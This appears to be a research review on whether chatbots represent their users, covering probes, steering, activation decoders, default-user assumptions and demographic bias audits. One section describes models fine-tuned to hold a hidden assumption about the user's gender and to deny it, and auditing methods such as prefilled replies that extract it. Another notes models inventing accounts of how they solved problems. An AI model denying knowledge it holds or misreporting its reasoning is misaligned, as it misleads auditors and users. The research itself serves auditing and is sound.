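*Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) counts a self-report as introspection only if it is accurate and causally connected to what it describes. Models can perform a task well without meeting this standard. Partway through training on a decision task, one model's decisions correlated at 0.82 with the correct ones, but its description of how it decided correlated at only 0.25 with what it did. The second correlation rose to 0.83 later in training.

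Steering offers a partial test for assumptions about users. If the probes and the model's statements refer to the same thing, steering the model should change its statements. The statements moved steadily in the expected direction for 17 of 27 probes in Llama 70B but only 15 of 36 in Llama 8B, so the connection is loose. These results are even weaker evidence of self-knowledge, because many of the probes were trained on another model's scores. A probe that uses Llama's activations to predict Gemini's score for a message may be detecting how needy the message sounds.

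Asking a model a question can change what is being measured. In *Don't Ask*, Martorell and Bianchi (2026) had eight small and medium-sized models rate their own states, such as how "happy" or "interested" they were, and compared the ratings with probe readings. Where the two were clearly related, the probe explained about 2% of the variation in the ratings when read before the question and 13.6% when read after it. A question about the length of the last reply shifted the probe readings just as much. Because the models were rating their own states, the result may not apply to assumptions about users, but nobody seems to have run the same before-and-after check on those.

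Verbalized assumptions are still useful, because they predict how a model will respond and have suggested directions that reduce flattery with little downside. But a single answer is weak evidence of what a model assumed when nobody asked it about its assumptions. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) recommends treating a model's belief as a hidden quantity that any one prompt measures with error, and estimating it from many prompts. For the cover letter, that could mean asking the model in several ways what the user wants, in separate conversations, and then checking whether the answers predict how many corrections it makes when someone sends the letter without that question.

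## Is there a representation of the user inside the model?

Asking a model about its user can change its assumptions about them, so researchers have also looked for those assumptions in the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Each layer of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B produces 4,096 of these numbers for every token (a word or piece of a word). If a model assumes the user is a pensioner, that guess should affect the activations before it affects the answer. Other researchers were already looking for this guess in 2024, when Jin and colleagues thought it was inaccessible.

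### How a linear probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe. To build one for gender, a researcher collects conversations labelled with the user's gender, runs them through the model and saves the activations from one layer at one point in the text as a list h. Training then finds a list of weights w and a constant b so that

p(male) = σ(w · h + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

is high for conversations with men and low for conversations with women. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results. The function σ turns the total into a probability, so a total of 0 gives 50% and a total of 2.75 gives 94%. The model itself stays the same throughout.

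A probe with 95% accuracy shows that a weighted sum of activations can separate the two groups of conversations. It doesn't show that the model represents anything about the user. Activations carry information about the words in the text, so if only the women in the dataset mention being pregnant, a probe can succeed by detecting "pregnant". High accuracy also doesn't show that the model uses the information when it answers.

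Steering, which Cheng and colleagues used on assumptions about what users want, tests whether it could. With the probe's weights as the direction, the activations become:

h′ = h + α · w / ‖w‖

Here ‖w‖ is the length of w, and α sets the strength. This raises the probe's total by α‖w‖, so the probe's reading is bound to change. The experiment tests whether the model's answer changes too.

### The first user probes

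In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (2024), Chen, Wu and colleagues trained probes for age, gender, education and socioeconomic status on Llama-2-Chat-13B. Real chats rarely come with facts about the user, so they had GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat write between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations for each attribute while playing users of a given kind. They dropped a non-binary category after finding gender identity confused with sexual orientation in the generated data.

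The study used two sets of probes. The "reading" probes used activations taken after an added prompt about the user, and were 94% to 98% accurate. The "control" probes used activations from the end of the user's own message, and were 91% to 96% accurate. The directions used for steering came from the control probes.

*From Victorian trains to chatbots, via high-dimensional geometry*, by two members of the team (Viégas and Wattenberg, 2024), gives an example in which a user in Boston asks how to get to Hawaii. With socioeconomic status set to middle, the chatbot mentioned direct and connecting flights. With it set to low, the chatbot said there were no direct flights, although whether direct flights exist does not depend on the user's income.

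*What Kind of User Are You?* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) extended the team's work to several open-weight chatbots. The researchers tested causation in two steps, measuring how much cues in the text changed the probe's reading and then how much changing that reading by steering changed the answer. Across 120 requests, steering had the same effects as putting the information about the user in the prompt. As they gradually raised the model's reading of a user's socioeconomic status, the items it suggested became steadily more expensive. They call these directions a "User Model" and suggest that it is a basic mechanism by which chatbots respond to people.

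The gender probes, trained only on synthetic conversations, were also right 89.5% of the time on Reddit comments by people who had stated their gender. This is better evidence than accuracy on more synthetic text, because the commenters weren't playing a part. But a simple classifier can also infer gender from word choice, and the published summary doesn't report how accurate one would have been on these comments.

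### How much do the words give away?

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplied that comparison for the 2024 probes. Garg argues that a probe's score means little without two reference points. The *floor* is how well a simple description of the input predicts the label without any language model, and the *ceiling* is the best score that the full input allows. The gap between them is the *headroom*, and the share of it that a probe recovers is

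U = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For the user probes, the simple description was a set of weighted counts of single words, word pairs and strings of two to four characters. Garg trained a classifier on these counts from the conversations that Chen and colleagues had released, and tested it on conversations held back from training.

| Attribute | Chance | Word and character counts (95% interval) | Reading probe | Control probe |
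|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 (0.97–0.99) | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 (0.89–0.94) | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 (0.96–0.98) | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 (0.95–0.98) | 0.97 | 0.95 |

Every reading probe scores within the interval for the counts, and every control probe scores below the counts. With the ceiling set to 1, the headroom is only 0.02 to 0.08, so U varies widely, with values such as 0.27 for the gender reading probe and −1.17 for the education control probe. Garg therefore relies on the raw accuracies.

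Counting only the words in the user's turns gave almost the same results (0.91 to 0.98), so the cues are in what the role-played users wrote. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy fell to 0.88 for age, 0.76 for gender and 0.90 for socioeconomic status. (The released data had no Llama-2-Chat conversations for education.) Garg concludes that part of the cue is the style of the model that wrote the conversations. That fits the drop for socioeconomic status, since a classifier both trained and tested on Llama-2-Chat's conversations reached 0.97. For gender, the same check reached only 0.77, so accuracy fell because Llama-2-Chat's men and women were harder to tell apart, whichever model's conversations the classifier was trained on.

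Garg applied the same method to three other well-known claims about what models represent, and parts of each held up. Probes trained on number comparisons to detect whether a statement is true were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, while predictions from word counts were at chance. Probes on a model trained to play the board game Othello could tell the model's own discs from its opponent's with 99% accuracy, against a floor of 81%. Probes for the locations of places around the world did much better than predictions from the spelling of the places' names, but probes for places within New York City did not.

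The user probes did badly because the role-played users had been written to reveal who they were. Garg says the accuracies therefore can't establish or rule out that the model represents its user. Any such representation would have to be based on the same revealing words. A listener who hears "my grandchildren" and "my pension" and guesses that the speaker is about 70 has made a real inference, even though counting words could give the same answer.

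Testing for a representation of the user requires text in which the words stay the same but the user changes. Viégas and Wattenberg compared the socioeconomic probe's readings for "I have a Rolls-Royce car" and "George told me his friend has a Rolls-Royce car", then repeated the comparison with other brands, from Kia upwards. A simple word-count classifier gives "Rolls-Royce" the same weight in both sentences, so the brand should matter equally whoever owns the car, whereas if the probe tracks the user, the brand should matter much more when the car is the user's own. They present the result as evidence that the model represents the user as well as the words. This is the most relevant reply to Garg's objection, although it comes from the slides of a talk, covers one attribute and uses template sentences.

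### Does the steering evidence survive?

Garg compares accuracy, which, as Garg notes, doesn't test whether a model uses the information. Steering provides evidence about that, so the objection largely doesn't apply to the steering results. The control probes were even less accurate than word counts, but adding their directions to the activations changed the answers.

Steering also has problems. Role-played users with little money presumably wrote words like "cheap" and "afford" more often, so a probe trained on their conversations might have learned a direction that represents budget travel in general rather than this user's small budget. Strengthening that direction would produce advice about cheap flights in either case. Comparing the effects of steering with those of stating the user's income doesn't settle this, because telling the model that the user is poor would also make it focus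 on budget travel.

A question about somebody else would help show what the direction represents. Suppose a user writes, "My rich uncle wants to go to Hawaii. What should he book?" If the direction represents the user's own status, lowering it should leave the recommended flights mostly unchanged. If it represents budget travel, the model will recommend cheap flights for the uncle too.

Strong steering can also put a model into a state that no real conversation would produce. A more convincing test starts with a real cue and cancels its effect on the probe's reading. *What gives you away*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes such a test with Llama-3.2-3B. Adding an emoji to a question about staying calm on a turbulent flight switched the gender reading to female and made the answer focus more on anxiety. Steering the reading back to male while keeping the emoji removed the change in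 the answer. This is a single example, but the same test on hundreds of questions would show how much of a cue's effect passes through the probe's direction.

The steering results support the claim that some chatbots contain directions that, when changed, make their answers resemble answers to a different sort of person. It is still unclear whether those directions represent the person or the topics such people talk about, so the results don't establish that the model represents its user.

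### Reading the guess that the model acts on

The labels in the 2024 work recorded which user a model had been told to play, but Llama-2-Chat's inference about that user could have differed. The research group Transluce built its method around this difference. *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) targets the model's *revealed belief*, the user attribute that its answers imply. For example, if a user mentions the Eiffel Tower, then asks for the dollar exchange rate, and the model answers in euros, it has acted as though the user were in France.

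They built their training data in four steps:

1. List 80 attributes, such as marital status or how often someone exercises, each with 3 to 20 possible values.
2. Write system prompts that reveal a value ("The user is a mother of 2 children") and separate user messages to which the attribute matters.
3. Have the model answer, and have GPT-4.1-mini judge which value, if any, the answer assumed.
4. Keep the pairs where the answers implied the intended value, and did so more strongly than when the system prompt was empty.

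The comparison in the last step was necessary because the model already favoured some values. It assumed by default that the user's country was the United States. The process left 78,964 examples for Llama 3.1 8B and 109,514 for the 70B version.

Choi and colleagues then trained a *decoder*, a copy of the model that receives activations instead of text and answers questions about them, such as "What does the model think the user's nationality is?" The decoder received activations only from the user's message, not from the system prompt. This partly answers Garg's objection. A message like "How many calories should I be eating per day?" reads the same whether the user exercises daily or monthly, so the decoder must rely on information the model carried forward from the system prompt. But the system prompt in these examples often stated the attribute outright, and carrying forward a stated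 fact is easier than inferring one.

PRISM, a collection of real conversations with survey data about the users, was a harder test. For Llama 3.1 8B, the decoder identified the user's gender 61% of the time, compared with 56% when the researchers asked the model directly. The decoder matched the model's revealed belief 73% of the time, more often than a linear probe trained on the users' actual genders did, as expected if it reads the model's own guess even when that guess is wrong.

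With the 70B model, the decoder was right about gender 47% of the time. Asking the model gave the right answer 26% of the time with an open question and 6% with multiple choice. Always guessing the more common gender would probably have been about as accurate as the decoder. Asking the smaller model worked well for most attributes other than gender. Chatbots may be less likely to state a guess about gender than about other attributes.

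The decoder's successes could have another explanation. The decoder is itself a language model, so it might reconstruct the user's message from the activations and make its own guess. Its guesses would tend to agree with those of the model it reads, because it starts with the same weights.

To test for a causal link, Choi and colleagues adjusted the activations in 20 small steps until the decoder's answer changed, for example from Switzerland to Lebanon, and checked whether the model's behaviour changed to match. It usually did when the decoder could read every layer. A decoder that read only a middle layer was about as accurate, but changing its answer affected the model much less, so a decoder can evidently be accurate by reading information that the model barely uses.

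In a further test, the researchers found sets of 14, 26 and 8 neurons that made the model treat a user as French, Indian and South Korean, respectively. Strengthening these neurons changed the country the model gave for the user. The decoder's readings changed too, although it had not been trained on anything like this. The message stayed the same, so the decoder was responding to a change inside the model. However, the test covered only a narrow behaviour. The model had to fill in the "country" line of an imaginary Wikipedia entry about the user, which is quite different from giving someone tax advice.

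Transluce's next system, described in *Predictive Concept Decoders* (Huang, Choi and colleagues, 2025), makes the readings easier to check by putting a bottleneck between the activations and the decoder. An encoder that doesn't see the question reduces the activations for each token to 16 active concepts out of 32,768, and the decoder has to answer from those concepts alone. The researchers first trained both parts on web text, where the decoder had to predict 16 tokens of a passage from the concepts found in the previous 16. They then trained the decoder on 78 of the 80 user attributes and tested it on the other two, gender and age. With enough web text, it did about as well as a decoder without the bottleneck.

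The concepts have written descriptions, so a person can see what a reading was based on. In one example with a female user, the active concepts included words such as "her", "girl" and "she", and in one with a male user they included the names "Jeff" and "Luis". Concepts like these look more like word associations than a statement about the person asking.

Huang and colleagues tested whether the decoder could reveal hidden information better than direct questioning. When they put the answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt and asked the model how it had solved the problem, it usually made up a clever method, while the decoder often reported the hint. They also inserted concepts such as "oceans" into the activations, and the decoder named them far more often than the model did. These results make it more plausible that decoders can recover information that a model leaves out of its answers,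 but none of the tests involved assumptions about users.

Anthropic's method needs no list of attributes. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe activations in plain text and another to rebuild the activations from the description. They used it on an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that sometimes answered English messages in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had fixated on the idea that the user's first language was Russian. This led the researchers to faulty training examples that paired prompts translated into English with replies still in the original language.

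That discovery is good evidence that the descriptions reflected something real. It is less clear that this was a belief about the user, since such examples would also train a model to predict a Russian reply, whoever was asking. The method can also invent details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that its descriptions were usually right about the general theme but could be wrong about specifics, which would include a user's age or job.

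### A planted assumption

With all these methods, nobody knows for certain what the model assumed. In *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by choosing the assumption and training it into the model. They fine-tuned copies of Google's Gemma 2 9B on 500 first-person questions about matters such as health and lifestyle, with answers that all suited a woman for one version and a man for the other. They also trained the models on further examples to deny knowing the user's gender.

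This training gives the model a default user whose gender the researchers know. The model assumes that gender for everybody, though no prompt mentions it. To check that the training had worked, the researchers asked two-choice questions whose right answer depended on the user's gender, without hinting at the gender. The original model did no better than chance. The fine-tuned models did about as well as the original model did when told the gender.

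A smaller model, Gemma 3 4B, was used to identify which gender the other model had learned to assume for the user. It could sometimes do so from the other model's answers to ordinary questions. It was more accurate when it also received words or features that interpretability tools had extracted from that model's activations. The same tools didn't help when applied to the original model, so the extra information came from the planted assumption and not from the wording of the questions.

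The tools also helped, but less, when the auditor asked about the gender directly and the model refused to answer, perhaps because a model can refuse without using any information about the gender. One tool sometimes produced words for both genders, which misled the auditor. Two methods that used only text did better than the tools, with success rates above 90%. One began the model's reply with words like "My secret is:" and let the model continue. The other had the model write part of the user's turn, much as *Magpie* did to generate user messages.

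So the activations encoded an assumption that the model denied having, but reading them wasn't the best way to find it. Real defaults may be harder to detect because they develop over all of training, not from 500 examples with a single purpose, and because an auditor wouldn't know in advance which attribute to look for.

### What a probe for the default would need

Most of the probes described here look for the inferred user, because their training conversations contain cues. Their reading on a message without cues isn't necessarily the default. *What gives you away* reports a reading of 94% male for a neutral question, from a score of 2.75 before conversion to a probability. Adding "As a dad of three" raised the score to 5.5, and adding "As a mum of three" lowered it to 0, which is 50%.

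These numbers look like Bayes' rule, which in logarithms becomes a sum:

ln [P(male | c) / P(female | c)] = ln [P(male) / P(female)] + ln [P(c | male) / P(c | female)]

The readings can't be the beliefs of a model that understands the phrase "As a mum of three". If they were, 2.75 would be the prior log-odds, and each phrase would add or subtract 2.75. "As a mum of three" would then be only about 16 times as likely to come from a woman as from a man, which is far too low.

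The more likely problem is the probe. It was trained only on conversations with men or women, so it outputs "male" or "female" even when nothing points either way. The output then depends on the constant b and on whether plain, short messages happened to resemble the men's or the women's in the training data. *Do LLMs change their minds about their users and know it*, another LessWrong post, reports predictions that were overwhelmingly "child" whatever group the user belonged to, which probably reflects a flaw in the probe rather than a model that takes everyone for a child.

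A probe for the default therefore needs many prompts without cues in its training data, and a third class for "no information":

p(k) = exp(w_k · h + b_k) / Σ exp(w_j · h + b_j)

where k is female, male or no information, and the sum runs over all three. The labels need care. If every prompt without cues goes into the third class, the probe will learn to recognize missing cues and will report "no information" even for a model that always answers as if to a man. The label should come from the model's behaviour, so that a prompt without cues counts as "no information" only if the answers to it favour neither gender.

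Transluce's data includes most of what is needed, such as answers given with an empty system prompt and a "none of the above" option for the judge. But Choi and colleagues used the empty prompt only as a baseline for choosing examples, and kept those where the model had clearly assumed something. They also found that the choice of question can create a default. When asked to write a story about the user in the third person, Llama nearly always made the character female, while prompts for an obituary and a Wikipedia entry gave less biased results. Behavioural labels would therefore have to come from many different questions.

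A researcher could test such a probe on the models with a planted gender. They would train the probe on the original Gemma, then run it on the versions that assume a woman and a man, using the same neutral questions for both. Because the questions would be identical, a classifier based on word counts would score exactly 50%. Any accuracy above that would have to come from the assumption, provided that fine-tuning hadn't changed the activations too much for the probe to work.

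## Which cues replace the default with a guess, and how good are the guesses?

A cue moves a model away from its default user only if some kinds of user are more likely than others to produce it. In the football example, "footy" was strong evidence because an Australian was ten times as likely as a Briton to write it. Stated identity should be the strongest cue, since few people say they are Black or 70 when they aren't. Names, dialects, topics and writing styles should be weaker, because different groups share them.

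Tonneau and colleagues measured this for race by asking three models whether the user was Black, White or of unknown race. They put a name or a stated identity in a stored note, such as "User name is Tyrone". For dialect, they translated the request into African American English, so that "I have had unexplained weight loss" became "I done had unexplained weight loss". They also used earlier conversations from real people who had reported their race. The table shows how often each cue for a Black user led the model to answer "Black".

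| Cue | Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-5.2 | OLMo 2 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated identity | 99.4% | 99.3% | 65.1% |
| Dialect | 14.5% | 9.7% | 0% |
| Name (three lists) | 4.7–11.2% | 8.6–35.6% | about 0% |
| Earlier conversation | under 2% | under 2% | under 2% |

Without a cue, Llama and OLMo guessed White for nearly every prompt, while GPT-5.2 answered "unknown". So Llama and OLMo mostly kept this default unless users stated their race.

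A cue can also change the answer without changing the model's guess about the user. OLMo never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet its outcomes for requests in African American English differed from those in standard English by 4% to 8%, the largest gaps of any model. It was probably responding to the wording itself, and the causal graph by Jin and colleagues omits this direct effect of wording.

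Writing style can be a strong cue when people write about themselves. *Language Models Model Us*, a 2024 post, tested GPT-3.5 on about 300 words from each of several hundred old dating profiles. The model guessed the writer's gender correctly 86% of the time (against a baseline of 50%), education 79% (56%) and ethnicity 82% (60%). Dropping profiles that contained words revealing the writer's gender lowered accuracy on gender only from 90% to 88%.

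The model did worse on age and sexuality. It got age right 66% of the time, against a baseline of 53%, but it was overconfident. Its Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the stated probabilities, was slightly worse than if it had quoted the population shares. It got sexuality right 67% of the time, while always guessing "straight" would have been right 93% of the time.

### What models assume in a neutral conversation

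*Reading Between the Prompts* (Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández, 2025) used 14,000 conversations built from templates to separate the effect of topics from the effect of stated identity. Each conversation began with a greeting, which sometimes stated the user's identity, followed by six requests for advice. In the neutral version, the requests were about things like bread, water and watching films. The study covered age, gender, race and socioeconomic status in three open-weight models: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 7B.

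The researchers measured each model's assumption in three ways. They trained linear probes to output either a group or "no information". They also appended a sentence such as "I think the race of this user is" and found which group's name had the lowest *surprisal*, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives a word. Finally, they asked the models direct questions ("What is my race?") and indirect ones whose answers depend on identity ("How much sleep should I get at my age?").

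The neutral conversations indicate the default. The table shows how often each method picked each group after six neutral requests. These rates are calculated from the paper's results for stereotyped topics and the differences it reports between stereotyped and neutral topics.

| Group | Gemma probe | Gemma surprisal | Llama probe | Llama surprisal | OLMo probe | OLMo surprisal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
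| Child | 100% | – | 90.4% | 10.4% | 0.9% | 28.4% |
| Teenager | 0% | – | 0% | 94.0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Adult | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0.2% | 68.0% |
| Older adult | 0% | – | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Female | 35.6% | 76.4% | 0.1% | 100% | 0% | 16.4% |
| Male | 60.6% | 25.2% | 0.3% | 0% | 1.5% | 84.8% |
| Asian | 7.4% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.8% |
| Black | 28.1% | 98.0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 93.6% |
| Hispanic | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
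| White | 7.9% | 1.6% | 0% | 99.6% | 0% | 1.6% |
| High status | 19.3% | 7.6% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.8% |
| Low status | 77.0% | 92.4% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 31.2% |

(The table omits Gemma's surprisal results for age, where three groups each have a share of 84% or more. Other surprisal shares sometimes add up to slightly over 100%, probably because of ties. The paper gives no matching figures for non-binary users.)

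The probes nearly always returned "no information" for OLMo, and for Llama on everything except age. Surprisal has no such option, so it always yields a group, and those groups don't form one consistent default user. For race, it yielded White for Llama but Black for Gemma and OLMo. Yet when Tonneau and colleagues asked OLMo directly, it guessed White for almost every prompt without a cue.

A word's surprisal may depend more on the word than on the user. "Low" is a natural way to finish a sentence about anyone's socioeconomic status, and "black" is a much more common word than "Hispanic". Measuring the surprisal of the same words after a sentence about a stranger, and subtracting it, would remove some of this effect.

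The "child" readings are also doubtful. A request like "I want to get some water, where should I go?" sounds like something a child would say, so the neutral templates may contain a cue. The researchers trained the probes only on greetings, which look different from a conversation six requests later. They also labelled every greeting that didn't mention identity "no information", so a "no information" reading may only mean that cues are missing.

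Direct questions revealed little, because the models hardly ever named a group. Indirect questions revealed more about gender. Llama's answers mentioned only women 18.2% of the time and only men 7.7%, while OLMo's mentioned only women 9.0% of the time and only men 20.9%. Both results match the surprisal readings, so there is reasonable evidence that Llama leaned female and OLMo male in these conversations.

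For race, the indirect questions themselves contained a cue. OLMo's answers mentioned only Black people 31.3% of the time and almost never only White people. One question asked for books or films that "represent people from my background". White Americans have less reason to ask that, because they are usually the norm in American publishing and film.

### What stereotyped topics do to the guess

In other conversations, the user didn't state an identity but asked about things associated with one group, such as miso soup or beer. Neplenbroek and colleagues chose these topics from 141 social science articles and an existing bias test. After six topics associated with Asian people, Gemma's probe classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time, up from 7.4% in neutral conversations. The rate rose from zero to 24.6% for Llama and stayed at zero for OLMo.

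When asked directly for these guesses, the models named the stereotyped group at most about 2% of the time. But when a user who had discussed such topics asked Llama for a story about a festival from "my culture", it wrote about Korean street food and K-pop. After conversations on topics associated with Hispanic people, 34.3% of Llama's answers to indirect questions about race mentioned only Hispanic people, compared with none after neutral ones.

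Some of this inference is legitimate, because the list included things that members of a group actually prefer as well as things people merely associate with them. Small differences also add up. Suppose an Asian user is twice as likely as anyone else to raise each of six topics, and the topics are independent. If a user raises all six, the odds that the user is Asian rise by a factor of 2⁶ = 64, so a prior of 7% becomes about 83%. But the topics aren't independent, since people who like miso soup often like other Japanese food, so a model that multiplies this way will be too confident.

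A guess that overrides what the user has said is harder to defend. In a third set of conversations, users stated one identity and then raised topics associated with another. When White users discussed topics associated with Asian people, Gemma's probe classified them as Asian 68% of the time and White 32%. Llama retained stated identities better, but when women discussed stereotypically male topics, its probe classified them as men 38.6% of the time.

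Gemma's errors were lopsided. When an Asian user discussed topics associated with White people, the probe still classified the user as Asian 98.6% of the time. The equivalent figures were 97.0% for Black users and 89.8% for Hispanic users. One would expect this if "White" topics are unmarked and so give the model little information about the speaker. A minority user can then discuss them without changing the model's guess, while a White user who discusses marked topics may cause the model to guess another group.

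The researchers then tried to correct the guesses by steering. Steering towards the stated identity worked well, making it the most expected group in over 77% of conversations. Steering towards "no information" mostly failed. For example, on topics associated with Hispanic people, the share of Llama's indirect answers that mentioned only Hispanic people rose from 34.3% to 42.0%. This supports the suspicion that the "no information" direction marks conversations where no identity has been stated, even if the model has still guessed one.

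### How good are guesses from real conversations?

Few people raise six stereotyped topics in a row, and a single real conversation often reveals little about the user. *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (Neplenbroek, Sarti et al., 2026) found that even Kimi K2.6, a frontier model, guessed only two of seven traits better than it would have by always choosing the largest group.

Months of conversation reveal more about a user. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, collected the full ChatGPT histories and demographic details of 1,057 consenting users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. They had Llama 3.3 70B remove every message in which users stated their demographics, then asked the same model to guess each user's country, gender and age bracket from the rest.

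They scored the guesses with F1, which combines two quantities for each group. *Precision* (P) is the share of guesses naming the group that are right, and *recall* (R) is the share of the group's members whom the model identifies:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The language model's F1, averaged over the groups in proportion to their size, was 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age. Always guessing the largest group would have scored 0.26, 0.52 and 0.23. A conventional classifier trained on word counts, style and topics scored 0.52, 0.64 and 0.48, so the language model did much better on country but only slightly better on age.

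Most of the evidence about country and gender came early. With only the first 5% of each history, the model already scored 0.70 on country and 0.71 on gender. But the averages hide large differences between groups:

| Group | Users | Correctly identified |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 697 | 89% |
| Women | 360 | 50% |
| Aged 18–24 | 389 | 69% |
| Aged 25–34 | 424 | 51% |
| Aged 35–44 | 185 | 35% |
| Aged 45 or over | 59 | 0% |
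| India | 456 | 95% |
| Brazil | 205 | 81% |
| Nigeria | 206 | 75% |
| Pakistan | 190 | 53% |

### Errors that fall back on the default user

The model took 165 of the 360 women for men, but only 56 of the 697 men for women. It didn't identify any user aged 45 or over. For 124 users it named a country outside the four in the study, including the United States 98 times and the United Kingdom 15 times. The errors leaned towards a young man in an English-speaking Western country, similar to the default user that several other studies describe.

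Zaman and Garimella read 600 of the explanations the model gave with its guesses and found four recurring stereotypes:

- Technical topics, such as Linux or finance, suggested a man.
- Technical skill suggested someone in the West.
- Fluent English without local words or currency suggested an American.
- Modern interests suggested someone young, even when a user over 45 was discussing 3D modelling software.

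The first matches the association between technical wording and men that Panda and colleagues found with single questions. The explanations may not be the real reasons for the guesses, but the errors follow the same pattern.

For gender and age, it is hard to tell a default from a reasonable guess. Two-thirds of the users were men and only 6% were 45 or over, so a model forced to choose on weak evidence would often do best to guess a young man. The prompts may also have encouraged this guess, because the gender prompt gave one example answer, "Male", and the age prompt's example was "18-24". Repeating the experiment with the examples reversed would be an easy way to check.

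Country gives better evidence of a default, because nobody in the study lived in the United States or Britain. But guessing the United States was still partly reasonable, since the model wasn't told which countries the users came from and many ChatGPT users are American. The wrong guesses also weren't all Western countries. The model got about 200 users' countries wrong, and the precision figures imply that it placed about 60 of them in India. When the evidence suggested South Asia, it seems to have guessed the region's largest country.

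Reading more of a user's history barely improved the model's guesses about the groups it misjudged most. It identified 46% of women from the first quarter of their messages and 50% from all of them. It identified no users aged 45 or over from a quarter of their messages, one from half, and none from all of them. It also identified none of the 18 Indian users in that age group from their Google searches or YouTube histories. If a model treats technical skill as a sign of youth, each further technical question from a 50-year-old programmer makes its guess worse, even though more evidence should eventually outweigh a prior.

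### Different cues, different conclusions

Researchers usually test how a model treats a group by choosing one cue for that group, often a list of names, but the choice of cue can change the conclusion. Tonneau and colleagues compared cues across nine combinations of three models and three kinds of advice. In eight of them, at least two cues led to different conclusions about whether Black or White users got the higher salary or were told "yes" more often, and the differences were larger than sampling error would explain. Gender cues also led to different conclusions in eight of the nine combinations.

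An audit that used a single cue would have found a different direction for the gap than the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender, though the majority may be wrong. Dialect and earlier conversations differed from the majority most often, and they are closer to what real users provide than a stored note about race is. The dialect comparison is uneven because it sets African American English against standard English rather than a dialect associated with White speakers.

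In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues (2026) found much the same with seven models and six cues for age, gender and race. They made 24 comparisons between groups with each cue. Names in the system prompt produced significant differences in only one comparison, real conversation histories in nine, and identities stated in the user's message in 20. For example, older users got salary recommendations up to $5,000 higher, but only when the prompt stated their age. At least one other cue produced exactly the same difference in only two of the nine comparisons where real histories produced one.

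They also found correlations of 0.91 to 0.96 between the answers given under different cues. High correlations here are weak evidence that the cues have the same effect, because some questions get a "yes" whoever is asking. The 0.66 that Tonneau and colleagues found is a better measure of this, because it is the correlation between shifts from the answer given without a cue.

The cues disagree partly because each changes more than the user's apparent identity. A conversation history makes the prompt longer and harder to read, while the translation into African American English made the prompt easier to read. Tonneau and colleagues found that reading difficulty helped predict the answers in all nine combinations of model and task. The race the model guessed helped predict them in seven, and in those it had a larger effect than the race the cue was meant to signal. GPT-5.2 recommended salaries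 $1,239 higher when it guessed that the user was Black than when it guessed White. The race signalled by the cue made a difference of $238, which wasn't statistically significant.

An audit should therefore use several cues that real users provide and report each cue's result separately, as Tonneau and colleagues recommend, because an average would hide disagreements between cues. It also needs controls that change the prompt in a similar way without signalling the group. For a stored note about race, the control could be a note about the user's favourite colour. Dialect is harder to control for, since a dialect associated with White speakers would also suggest a region or social class.

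Auditors should also ask the model, in a separate run, who it thinks the user is. Llama recognised hardly any Black users as Black from their earlier conversations, so if it gave them the same advice as White users, that would be weak evidence of equal treatment.

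## Do models adjust their style to the person they are talking to?

A model can respond to a user's wording without guessing anything about the user, as OLMo did with African American English. Researchers have studied how far chatbots copy their users by using measures of convergence from human conversation. They have found a lot of copying, but much less evidence that models tailor their writing to a particular listener.

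### How to measure convergence

A common measure starts with a feature that a message either has or lacks, such as a negation ("not", "never"). Researchers find how often speaker B's replies contain it overall, which is the baseline. Then they look only at replies to messages in which speaker A used it, and see how much the rate changes:

convergence of B to A = P(B uses it | A just used it) − P(B uses it)

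Suppose a user sends a model 200 messages, 50 of which contain a negation. The model uses a negation in 80 of its 200 replies, so its baseline is 40%. It uses one in 30 of its 50 replies to messages with a negation, which is 60%. The model's convergence score is 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. A score of zero would mean that the user's negations made no difference to how often the model used them.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for a model that says "not" often, whatever the user writes. Another way to control for chance similarity is to compare each reply with a randomly chosen message from a different conversation. Any two English messages share many common words, so only similarity beyond that level counts as convergence.

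Neither control removes the effect of a shared topic. If someone asks about a broken printer, the reply will contain the word "printer", but this only shows that the model answered the question. Researchers therefore often count function words, such as pronouns, articles and prepositions, which depend less on the topic.

### Do models copy more than people do?

Blevins, Schmalwieser and Roth (2025), in *Do language models accommodate their users?*, had 16 open-weight models take over one speaker's part from the sixth turn of existing conversations. The conversations came from everyday dialogues by English learners, film scripts and American radio interviews. The researchers compared each line a model wrote with the speaker's original line and with a random line from another conversation.

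They measured how closely each line matched the previous turn. For length and function words, the score was 1 − |a − b| / (a + b), where a and b are the values in the two turns. A 10-word reply to a 30-word message scores 0.5 for length. The table shows how often models scored significantly higher than each comparison, across 48 combinations of model and dataset.

| Feature | Higher than random lines | Higher than the human's lines |
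|---|---|---|
| Length | 81% | 63% |
| Reuse of words | 85% | 79% |
| Proper nouns in common | 100% | 35% |
| Function words | 92% | 10–56%, depending on the type of word |

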